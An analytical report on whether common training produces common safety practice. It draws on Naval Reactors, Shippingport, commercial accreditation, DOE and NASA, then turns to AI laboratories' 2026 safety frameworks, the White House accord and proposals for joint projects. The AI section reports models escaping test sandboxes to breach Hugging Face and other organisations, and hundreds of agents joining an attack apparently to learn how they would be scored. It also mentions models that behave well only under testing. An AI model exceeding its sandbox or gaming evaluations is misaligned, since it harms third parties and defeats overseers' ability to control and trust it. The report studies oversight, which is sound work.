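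During the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in March 1979, operators made an error that they had been taught. The reactor's pressuriser, a tank partly filled with water, controls the pressure of the cooling system. According to the President's Commission on the accident, which reported later that year, operators had learned to keep this tank from filling completely. When its level rose, they cut back the emergency cooling water, although a valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing water. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in a similar event eighteen months earlier, but closed off the leak in time. The two crews worked for separate companies, and neither had been ordered to act as it did. Similar instruments may have misled them as much as similar teaching did, because both plants came from the same manufacturer.

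Naval Reactors tries to counter this risk by demanding disagreement. Kauffman said that Bowman often refused to believe that an issue had no dissenters. According to NASA, the office's technical requirements also call for several safety analyses by different groups, so that one group may notice what another has missed. Both measures help when somebody has doubts, but they help less when everyone has learned the same assumption, because an engineer asked to dissent may find nothing to object to.

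### Shippingport

The Shippingport power station provides the best long record of a private company working under naval standards. Duquesne Light, a Pittsburgh utility, ran its reactor from December 1957 to October 1982, while Naval Reactors set the rules and kept a representative in the control room at all times. According to Duncan, the representative on watch had to shut the plant down only twice, both times in 1958. The first shutdown, on 15 March, came because he thought the utility was cooling the reactor too quickly. The second, on 10 June, lasted until the utility had corrected faults in the nuclear instruments.

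If interventions had been equally likely at any time, the chance of both happening in the first half-year or so would have been less than 1 in 1,000. Something therefore improved after June 1958. The operators may have absorbed the government's standards, but new equipment also tends to fail most often early on, and the second shutdown involved equipment.

Rickover imposed severe discipline on his representatives. The representative on watch could leave the control room only under an approved emergency procedure. He toured the room every hour, logged the results and could do no other work, not even update a manual. Rickover forbade first names and jokes, and had shifts arranged so that a representative did not always work with the same operators. Lapses still occurred. Rickover once sent an engineer to tighten the instructions, then made them even stricter before they took effect.

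Most of these representatives had not attended the Bettis school. They were usually serving or former enlisted sailors who had completed the Navy's operator training and served on a nuclear ship. They took an eight-hour written examination at Shippingport, then an oral one before senior engineers in Washington. Only their manager was an engineer from headquarters or a field office. The station's record is therefore better evidence about naval operating standards than about a graduate course in reactor design.

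Close supervision, and not only common training, could explain the low number of shutdowns. Kauffman told the Safety Board that Naval Reactors representatives very rarely had to stop work, because sites usually stopped it themselves first. The sites knew how serious it was for a representative to step in. If a representative shut down a training reactor, for example, the site could not restart it without the director's agreement. Duquesne's operators may likewise have followed the rules because someone with the power to stop them was watching.

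Rickover gave the representatives much of the credit. Some of his engineers thought he overstated the representatives' importance. They attributed the record to the station's design and construction. Rickover replied that one incompetent person could wreck a plant no matter how good its design was. Both sides knew Shippingport well, and Duncan reports no evidence that settled the argument.

Written procedures may also explain common practice. When the station started up with a new core in August 1977, the operators raised the control assemblies for seven seconds, waited twenty-three and repeated the cycle. Named people had to sign for each step before the next could begin. Operators with quite different training would have acted much the same if they had followed that procedure exactly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the new core in 1976 on condition that Naval Reactors kept strict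 control of design, construction and operation, as well as the training and qualification of operators.

### Accreditation in the commercial industry

Most commercial plants had no naval representative in the control room. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's members asked how their training requirements compared with the Navy's. Denton (1979) answered that July in *Comparison of the Navy and NRC/Industry Training and Requalification Programs*. He based his description of the Navy on Rickover's own statement to Congress, so it shows what the Navy required rather than what an outsider saw.

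| | Navy, 1979 | Commercial plants, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of trainees | The Navy selected them | Utilities selected them, with guidance from the commission |
| Classroom teaching | About 700 hours over six months | At least 500 hours of lectures for people joining a running plant |
| Formal qualification | All the ship's reactor operators, each for his own speciality | Control-room operators and their supervisors |
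| Emergency practice | Drills on the ship, using real operations where practical | Talking through procedures at the controls, often with simulator training |
| Requalification | Every two years | Every two years |

The gap in teaching hours was smaller than one might expect after the accident. The Navy's larger advantages, which a comparison of syllabuses alone would have missed, were its control over selection, the wider reach of its qualifications and its use of real drills.

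The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of Nautilus. Congress added pressure with a 1982 law that gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission twelve months to issue training regulations or guidance. According to the commission's history of its training rules, the industry's National Nuclear Accrediting Board held its first formal meeting in August 1983. Five training programmes at Duke Power's Oconee station in South Carolina received accreditation.

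A utility seeking accreditation first evaluates its own training. A team from the institute then visits, and the board decides. According to an early account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the institute took a programme to the board only when confident of success. The board could approve it with some problems still open, provided it received frequent reports on them. Two years later the utility had to send a status report, but this did not involve a visit. A high approval rate under these rules would mean little, because weak programmes would not have reached the board.

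Accreditation requires every plant to use the same method, known as the systematic approach to training, but not to teach the same course. The utility analyses a job, derives learning objectives from it, teaches to those objectives, tests the trainees and revises the course in light of their later work. Two plants may use this method correctly and teach different things about pumps because their pumps differ. Their courses may also differ because one plant analysed the job badly, a mistake that a common method makes easier to find but doesn't prevent.

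By the time of one Nuclear Regulatory Commission evaluation, the board had accredited 369 programmes at 60 sites. Senior commission staff had attended nearly all the board's meetings and judged its reviews independent and of high quality. But observers worried that the institute's teams might apply its criteria differently from plant to plant. The institute responded by training its reviewers, meeting with team leaders and having senior managers check every visit report.

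Every operating power reactor in the country later had accredited training, according to another report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission accepts accreditation as one way of meeting its own rules. Accrediting training at every reactor was an achievement, since the scheme had to work across competing designs and many owners, but it does not show how accreditation affected the people running the plants.

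Safety figures also improved over the same period. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that unplanned automatic shutdowns have fallen sharply since 1985. In the 2007 fiscal year there were about 50 at roughly 104 plants, or one for every two plants, and safety systems activated about 25 times. In Entergy's *Credibility, Competency, Teamwork at the Core of Nuclear Training Programs’ Accreditation*, the utility's general manager of training links safe operation directly to the quality of training, which may be right, although he was describing his own department's work.

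These averages cannot separate the effect of training from the effects of better equipment, better maintenance and stricter regulation, all of which could have reduced shutdowns. They also cannot show whether practice became more alike, because an average can fall when the worst plants improve or when only the best ones do. Detecting convergence would also require data on the spread between plants.

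The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *2000 annual training report* describes how its staff record human errors from event and inspection reports in a database and identify those related to training. A drop in these errors would be better evidence of effective training than a drop in shutdowns. But the count depends partly on judgment, because an analyst has to decide whether an operator who skipped a step had never learned it or was careless.

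### The Department of Energy's qualification programme

The Department of Energy tried to raise the competence of its own staff outside Naval Reactors. In June 1993 the Safety Board recommended that the department improve its technical capability at defence nuclear sites. The department responded with a technical qualification programme, which set standards of knowledge and skill for federal staff in safety posts. The board's 1996 report, *The DOE Technical Personnel Problem*, found that the department still did not have all the expertise it needed. It added that stricter outside regulation would not remove the need for that expertise.

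Naval experience influenced this criticism. Kauffman told the board in 2003 that former Naval Reactors staff had written part of the 1996 report, and that several past and present board members came from the programme. The critics therefore had some reason to think well of the model they recommended, though that does not make their criticism wrong.

The Department of Energy revised its plan in May 1998 and adopted new principles for the qualification programme. All its field and programme offices then completed a second round of assessments, according to a letter from the department to the board. In October 1999 the department asked the board to close the matter, citing "significant progress" and the existence of the programme (Department of Energy 1999). The board agreed in November, more than six years after its recommendation, according to the department's chronology.

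Within five years, a 2004 recommendation on the oversight of hazardous nuclear work raised the issue of competence again. In response, the Department of Energy promised further improvements in recruiting, training, qualifying and keeping technical staff. Its *Federal Technical Capability Program 2009-2010 Biennial Report* states that the department finished these actions in March 2009.

Thirteen years later, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Review of DOE Safety Oversight Effectiveness* (2022) found that the department had not clearly documented whether it had enough staff for effective oversight, and that its plans needed work to ensure enough technical capability went into it. Only some offices worked out their staffing needs from specific duties. Individual experts mostly used their own judgment to decide the mix and depth of checks at operating facilities, with guidance that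 differed between offices.

Oversight practice differed even between two federal offices at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory site in New Mexico. Contractors there, as elsewhere, run systems for finding their own safety problems, and federal staff are supposed to judge whether those systems work. One office's oversight procedures had no criteria for judging them. The other office's procedure listed qualities to look for but no measurable standard, and that office's managers had not carried out the evaluations it required.

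A common qualification system had evidently not produced common practice, which is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that certificates are not enough. But the board's staff reviewed oversight as a whole, so they could not tell whether the offices differed because of training, staff shortages, unclear procedures or different missions. The department also did not have the Navy's combination of one full-time school and one technical authority, so its experience is stronger evidence against relying on qualification alone than against the Bettis course.

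### NASA's comparison

NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia in February 2003, before it had done most of that year's study of Naval Reactors. The study's report found that NASA had no formal, recurring requirement to train programme managers and their teams in system safety and safety-critical decisions. Naval Reactors had such a requirement, and its Challenger seminar was part of the training.

NASA's team proposed mandatory, recurring safety training for the agency's managers, along with a stronger engineering organisation, more independent safety checks and new ways of making decisions. The team did not try to estimate how much each change would contribute, and could not have done so from its comparison.

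Naval Reactors set requirements that it expected designers to meet. NASA often set ambitious goals, knowing that some designs would fall short, and let the programme manager sign a waiver for each exception. Even with the same training, therefore, a naval engineer would normally have to reject a part that missed its specification, while a shuttle engineer could start a formal process for accepting the risk.

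Naval waivers are rare, but a count of them would understate how often Naval Reactors changed what it considered acceptable. Thomas Beckett, then the office's deputy director, told the Safety Board that when a waiver seemed justified, the specification was usually too narrow. The office more often broadened the specification than granted the waiver, which keeps the rule and the practice in agreement.

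The machines differed too. NASA judged that naval reactors have large safety margins and usually give people time to respond, whereas a shuttle failure could quickly become catastrophic. Engineers with more time to consult colleagues will look better trained. Naval Reactors had also accumulated more than 5,400 reactor-years of experience by 2003.

Kauffman, a Naval Reactors official who later described the same practices to the Safety Board, helped prepare the comparison and check its accuracy. His involvement makes factual mistakes about the office less likely, but it also means the favourable account did not come wholly from outsiders. Beckett himself warned the board that the lessons might not transfer to organisations with different missions, cultures, leadership or experience.

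### Cheating in naval examinations

Naval operators have cheated in their examinations at least twice since 2010. The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy exam-cheating may fall into 'grey area'* reports that in 2010 sailors on the submarine USS Memphis received answers by email, took tests unsupervised and openly asked officers for answer keys. The Navy called it a rare lapse, but some former officers described it as an extreme case of shortcuts that crews on other submarines also took.

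The second case involved instructors. In February 2014 the Department of Defense (2014) announced that senior enlisted sailors at the nuclear training unit in Charleston, South Carolina, had allegedly shared a written qualification examination. According to the Press Herald, they were experienced operators who had returned from the fleet to teach and had to qualify again. *Navy Probes Cheating Allegations at Nuke Reactor School* (Garamone, 2014) reported that about 30 of the unit's 150 watch-standers were initially under investigation.

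By August the Navy was expelling at least 34 sailors, and ten others were under criminal investigation. PBS's *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (2014) reported that the cheating had gone undetected for at least seven years. CBS News' *Navy kicks out 34 for cheating on nuclear training tests* gives a breakdown of the 68 sailors whom investigators had implicated:

- 34 lost their place in the nuclear programme and faced discharge from the Navy
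- 2 had played a minimal part, and the Navy suspended their punishment
- 32 were later cleared

Dividing the 36 people found to have taken part by the staff of 150 does not give a cheating rate. The 150 counts staff at one moment, but the cheating lasted for years, during which many people presumably came and went. An unknown number of earlier cheats may also have left undiscovered.

If Naval Reactors still audited its training sites every two years, at least three audits of Charleston failed to uncover the cheating, which a check of certificates alone would not have revealed. Admiral John Richardson, then the director, promised to hold officials accountable for letting it continue undetected, according to Courthouse News.

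It is less clear how much required knowledge the certified sailors lacked. In 1979 a student qualifying at a prototype also had to stand supervised watches and satisfy a three-person board, which included someone from the Naval Reactors field office. If Charleston still used similar checks, a sailor could have cheated on a written exam and still been able to run the plant. Some of the former officers quoted after the Memphis case complained that the examinations had little to do with the skills sailors needed. If they were right, the cheating hid less incompetence than it appears to, though passing honestly was also weaker evidence of competence.

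These cases concern operators, and there is no public evidence of cheating at the Bettis school, but the cases still bear on the theory. The Charleston sailors had the same training, worked together and behaved alike without orders from above, but their common practice was to cheat by sharing answers. People in a close professional group learn from their colleagues as well as from the syllabus, and colleagues can teach them which rules they may ignore.

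### Separating training from everything else

Bowman attributed the naval record to central authority, selection, training, conservative engineering and audits together. That may be accurate, but it makes it very hard to tell how much of the record is due to training. At least four other features of the programme could make its engineers and contractors act alike even without the Bettis school.

Selection could produce common practice before the first lesson. People chosen for the same qualities may question a weak proposal in similar ways whatever course they take. Standard designs also reduce the number of different decisions engineers have to make. By 2003 the programme had put 27 plant designs into 210 ships, about eight ships per design, so an engineer often faced a question that a colleague had already answered.

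Long contracts give companies time to learn what the customer wants. NASA counted three prime contractors and only 30 to 35 critical suppliers, many of which depended heavily on naval work. Companies also learn when the customer refuses approval. If the customer sent back every proposal that lacked a cold shutdown margin, a contractor would soon include one, even if nobody on its staff had taken a course in reactor theory.

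None of the cases holds these features constant. Shippingport had one plant, one utility and a government representative who could stop the reactor. Accreditation spread through the commercial industry while regulation and equipment were changing. The Department of Energy introduced qualifications without a single technical authority like the Navy's. Its poor results suggest that the authority matters, but weaker training could also explain them, since nobody has shown that the department's training was as good as the Navy's.

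Naval Reactors could run a fairer test on its own recruits. Some may already have to wait for a place at Bettis, and the office could choose at random who goes first. Both groups would have passed the same interviews, and would work on the same designs with the same contractors and the same authority. After the first group returned, both groups would review the same old proposals, into which senior engineers had inserted errors.

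The office would need to measure agreement and accuracy separately. Suppose two engineers each approve 90 per cent of proposals. They would agree on 82 per cent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so that level of agreement would not be evidence of common practice. If they agreed on 95 per cent, they would be about 72 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement ((0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.72).

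If the Bettis graduates agreed more often and found more of the inserted errors, the office could credit the course with both improvements. Greater agreement while they kept missing the same errors would suggest that the course had taught them to overlook the same faults. The senior engineers could not insert errors they did not recognise themselves, so some of the errors should come from people trained elsewhere, or from old proposals whose faults became known only in service. With so few recruits a year, the office would need several classes to distinguish a modest effect from chance.

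## Safety standards and staff training at AI laboratories in 2026

Naval Reactors could test its engineers on faulty proposals because it has a single set of requirements that defines an error. Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no such shared requirements. Each writes its own safety framework, a public document on how it will assess and limit the dangers of its models. In 2026, models under test at two of these companies broke into other organisations' computer systems, and six companies then signed a voluntary White House accord on controls and audits. As of early December, the accord's published terms set deadlines for hiring auditors but no training standard for the auditors or the companies' staff.

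### How Anthropic and OpenAI judge a dangerous model

Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Both have to decide what to do when a new model becomes good at breaking into computer systems, an ability that alarmed officials in 2026. The table compares the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting this framework, so the OpenAI column may be out of date now or soon.

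| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for cyber capability | None in this policy | High, then Critical |
| Meaning of the threshold | Not applicable | High: the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: it could open new ones |
| What the company assesses | The overall risk from its models, in a report every three to six months | The likelihood of severe harm, taking safeguards into account |
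| Who advises | Internal experts, and outside reviewers in some cases | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership |
| What follows | Anthropic publishes its reasons for going ahead, and promises delay only in certain competitive situations | High: no release without adequate safeguards. Critical: safeguards during development as well |

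Anthropic's policy has thresholds for ordinary chemical and biological weapons, for novel ones, for misaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and for the automation of research, but none for hacking. Anthropic's separate documents on its duties under laws such as California's SB 53 may cover hacking. The gap is still surprising because, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, the process behind a June 2026 presidential order on AI began with the news in April that Anthropic's model Mythos posed serious hacking risks.

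An engineer who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would have to learn a different way to assess a model's hacking skill. At OpenAI, the engineer would ask whether the model had reached the High or Critical level. Under Anthropic's policy, the engineer would probably ask whether the skill made one of the four listed dangers more likely, for example by helping a misaligned model sabotage the company's safety work. Both questions might lead to the same safeguards, but a lecturer could not teach either as the industry's rule.

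On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described stronger monitoring and containment during training. On 1 September, the company named Astra its first model at the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

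At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who decide whether to release a model work for the company that wants to release it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protection, and the company's leadership then makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the board and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a risk report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous. At Naval Reactors, by contrast, an engineer who works for the government rather than the company makes the decision.

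In its policy, Anthropic recommends an arrangement closer to the naval one, in which third parties would govern all the relevant developers and determine whether their safety arguments are adequate. It also warns that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment. This warning matters more now that Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" for future models instead of a fixed list of required controls, which it found too rigid. This is close to what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Checking a safety case takes more judgment than checking a list, so it depends more on the reviewer's training.

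### A threshold that readers misunderstood

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is partly numerical, but people interpret it differently. A model can cross it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. AI can also cross it by doubling the rate of AI progress.

The policy explains doubling with an example. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective scale of the models grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which is growth by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. A reader who doubled 9 to get 18 would conclude far too early that the threshold had been crossed.

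Readers of Anthropic's February policy pointed out that it was unclear what had to double for the threshold to be crossed, according to the version history on the company's website (Anthropic, 2026). The text could have meant AI progress or researchers' productivity. These differ because a laboratory whose researchers work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI sped up research but progress from other sources slowed by as much.

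A class working through examples would probably have found both problems quickly, because the students would have given different answers. A course on these rules would need frequent revision. Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026 and had revised it four more times by 8 July, 134 days later, which is less time than the Bettis course takes. But several of those revisions were small, and a lecturer could have covered them in an afternoon.

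### Tests that reached real systems

AI laboratories test a model's hacking ability by giving it targets to attack in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from other systems. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model reached systems outside the sandbox during an internal test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, treats it as the first in a series of incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints.

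Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) later reported, citing The New York Times, that Anthropic's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August.

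Misconfiguration is the cause that training could most plausibly reduce, because the person who sets up a test can learn to check, before the model starts, whether the sandbox has a route to the internet. But a technical barrier may do more. For example, if a laboratory ran 5,000 tests a year and misconfigured one in 1,000, five tests a year could reach real systems. Training that halved the error rate would reduce that to two or three a year. A second barrier that failed once in 100 times would reduce it to one every twenty years.

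The calculation assumes that the two barriers fail independently. If one tired engineer sets up both from the same faulty instructions, they may well fail together. The laboratory would therefore still need staff who understood why it had two barriers, much as a naval designer has to understand why a core must shut down even with its strongest control rod stuck out.

OpenAI's response was mainly technical. According to eWeek, it tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. These measures protect against both careless testers and models that try to escape.

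The models' own behaviour was part of the problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack in the Hugging Face case, mainly, it seemed, to find out how the test would be scored. Staff training would not remove that tendency from a model, but it could teach testers to expect it, which would help only if they had the time and authority to act.

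Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about model security months before the breach and that the company ignored them. Executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. If this account is right, the employees who raised concerns already knew enough, but they needed the power to stop the test, which every member of a naval joint test group has. Training the executives might have helped a little, but they would still have been under pressure to move quickly.

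Late reporting is harder to assess. Anthropic's disclosure came at least three months after the earliest of the tests it concerned, but that does not show when the company discovered the breaches. Training could have brought the disclosure forward if testers had not recognised the breaches, whereas a legal deadline would have been more useful if they had told their managers at once and the managers had waited.

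Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, seemed to favour such a rule. He told an interviewer in October that companies were responsible for what their products did. MeriTalk reports that he cited the visa applications when explaining why the government was considering mandatory incident reports. If reports became mandatory, staff could learn what counts as an incident, whom to tell and how soon. But Clayton was speaking about companies, which can accept responsibility without deciding which employees must report an incident.

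### What the companies require of staff and reviewers

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 contains no rule on how the company's staff should train or qualify. "Internal subject matter experts" assess the risks and draft the report, but the policy does not define an expert. Anthropic may well have internal training that it does not publish. In October 2024 it listed planned security measures, all of which it described as non-binding. They included educating employees about insider risk, the danger that someone inside the company steals or damages its models.

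At the same time, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some tests had left out basic methods for bringing out a model's full ability. One of these is best-of-N, in which testers let the model try a task several times and keep the best result. A model that succeeds in 20 per cent of independent attempts has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.8^10). A tester who allowed only one attempt could therefore underestimate what an attacker could achieve with the model by trying repeatedly.

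Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. Still, a common course could prevent this kind of error. The method is simple, can be examined, and applies to every company's models. Two laboratories that used different numbers of attempts would also get different results for identical models, so their figures could not be compared even if neither had made a mistake.

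Some of Anthropic's other rules could spread knowledge among staff without a course. At least 200 employees must receive the full text of each risk report, and almost everyone else gets a lightly redacted version. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and can report them to someone other than the officer in charge of it. But the policy has no equivalent of Rickover's pink copies, which let senior staff examine the reasoning of junior staff.

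The policy is more specific about the outsiders who review Anthropic's risk reports. They need significant experience of testing for dangerous capabilities, and should know how such tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only because it is being trained or tested. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved in a review must not be relatives, partners or housemates of its employees.

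But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and they do not have to pass an examination. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this work. Outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, or if a report has important deletions and covers a model past the threshold for automated research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls that threshold a very high bar.

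About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were sound. This review resembles the management oversight that Krahn attributed to most of the Department of Energy. A reviewer of a risk report does consider the reasoning and evidence, as a naval engineer would, and can publish a disagreement but cannot refuse approval.

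In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a laboratory. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). The nearest naval equivalent is the field representative, who had to qualify for a particular site. An evaluator without similar preparation would depend on the laboratory's staff to explain its systems, and might mistake a confident explanation for a good one.

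Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) describes OpenAI's plan for a Frontier Risk Council, on which experienced cyber defenders would work closely with the company's teams. OpenAI also worked with other companies on cyber threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that it and other leading laboratories started in 2023. The forum could be well suited to host a common course because it already brings competitors together, though a course run by the industry would not be independent of it.

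### Testing by the federal government

Government testers could spread a common practice by examining several companies' models in the same way. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that developers had also partnered with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's office for this work.

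In the same document, OpenAI argues that the government has resources no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computers and experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence. OpenAI was arguing for federal rules, so it had a reason to praise federal expertise, but its point about classified intelligence is sound. A company's biologist may correctly judge how well a model answers questions about a pathogen, yet have no access to intelligence on who is trying to use that pathogen as a weapon.

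Testing agreements can make companies' practices more alike without any teaching. If federal testers repeatedly find that a laboratory has underestimated its models' abilities by allowing only one attempt per task, the laboratory will probably allow more. As with naval engineers, this works only to the extent that the testers are as skilled as the companies' best people.

In early August the administration also finished a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models, but reportedly decided not to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. The framework might contain training requirements, but auditors, university teachers and companies outside the arrangement could not use it as a common standard unless they were allowed to read it.

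### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the AI chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft had agreed to federal testing in May. Its chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

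The accord is one page long and has no legal force. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
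- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

This is much like how large companies control their accounts, but financial auditors work to published accounting standards and need a professional qualification to sign an opinion. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common government auditor or single testing method. Six companies could hire six auditors, and one auditor could pass a sandbox that another would have failed. Commercial nuclear plants, by contrast, had a single board to accredit their training.

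The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to set a training standard. The accord also leaves open whether its steps will become law. Duball reports that it has no announced means of enforcement for now, and Trump called it "morally binding".

Officials and companies set the first dates on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls were due by 31 January 2027. The companies would also aim for their board committees to meet by that day to review compliance.

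The auditor may therefore be in place a month before the standards are. This could be useful if the companies want an auditor's advice on writing them, but an auditor who helps write a standard is not the ideal person to judge it afterwards. The White House's wording, "minimum internal standards", also leaves it unclear whether all six companies will adopt the same minimum. None of the announced dates concerns the internal teams' training or the auditors' qualifications.

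### Clayton's task force

Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff. Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, and AFP noted that he had no background in the technology industry. A body that coordinates agencies needs less engineering knowledge than one that approves designs, though Rickover would have objected to Clayton's lack of industry background.

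So far the task force has mostly done coordination work. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it adopted a charter and planned how to follow up on the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). It also asked the president's council of science advisers to study the risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The charter includes a review of how companies report breaches and hacks, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The published accounts of the task force's work do not mention a course or qualification for laboratory staff.

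The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Its planned work includes guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors who ask whether a company took reasonable precautions may also ask how it trained the people responsible. That would give companies a legal reason to keep good training records, although the naval cheating cases suggest that such records can prove little.

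Clayton's group had 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play. That period, counted from 4 October, ends on 1 February 2027, one day after the companies' deadline for their own minimum standards. The companies would probably have written their rules and chosen their auditors before they received any federal recommendation on training.

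## How a government-set course for several AI laboratories could work

The White House accord does not let any government engineer refuse a training run or a release, so graduates of an AI course modelled on the Bettis school would have no authority over either. A public or joint AI project could give them that authority, and several published proposals would create one while leaving the laboratories privately owned.

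### Proposals for a joint project

The philosopher William MacAskill comes closest to the naval arrangement in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he presents as work in progress. He proposes that a coalition of democratic countries pay for the development of AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project and contract development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most questions. Deploying a system, or releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

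MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that governments founded in the 1960s. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, outside companies competed for contracts to develop its technology.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for a partnership between the US government, its allies and the companies. He argues that buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and that seizing them would meet fierce legal and political opposition. The government also has little recent experience of running large enterprises. It would do better with willing partners, and companies are more likely to cooperate if they can still profit from their models.

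An AI company that expected to profit from selling a model would have a strong reason to argue for its release, which would make the approvers' job harder than it is at Naval Reactors. In 2003, by contrast, the operator of Bettis earned a fixed fee whether or not headquarters accepted a proposal.

Other writers would give the government less control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes that the heads of the leading laboratories disclose their plans in confidence and develop shared safety protocols. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* uses the federal partnership with drug companies that sped up COVID-19 vaccines as its model. In Plan A, a scenario from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, existing companies keep training models in data centres that the United States and China both monitor. The two governments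 jointly raise a limit on the models' abilities, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

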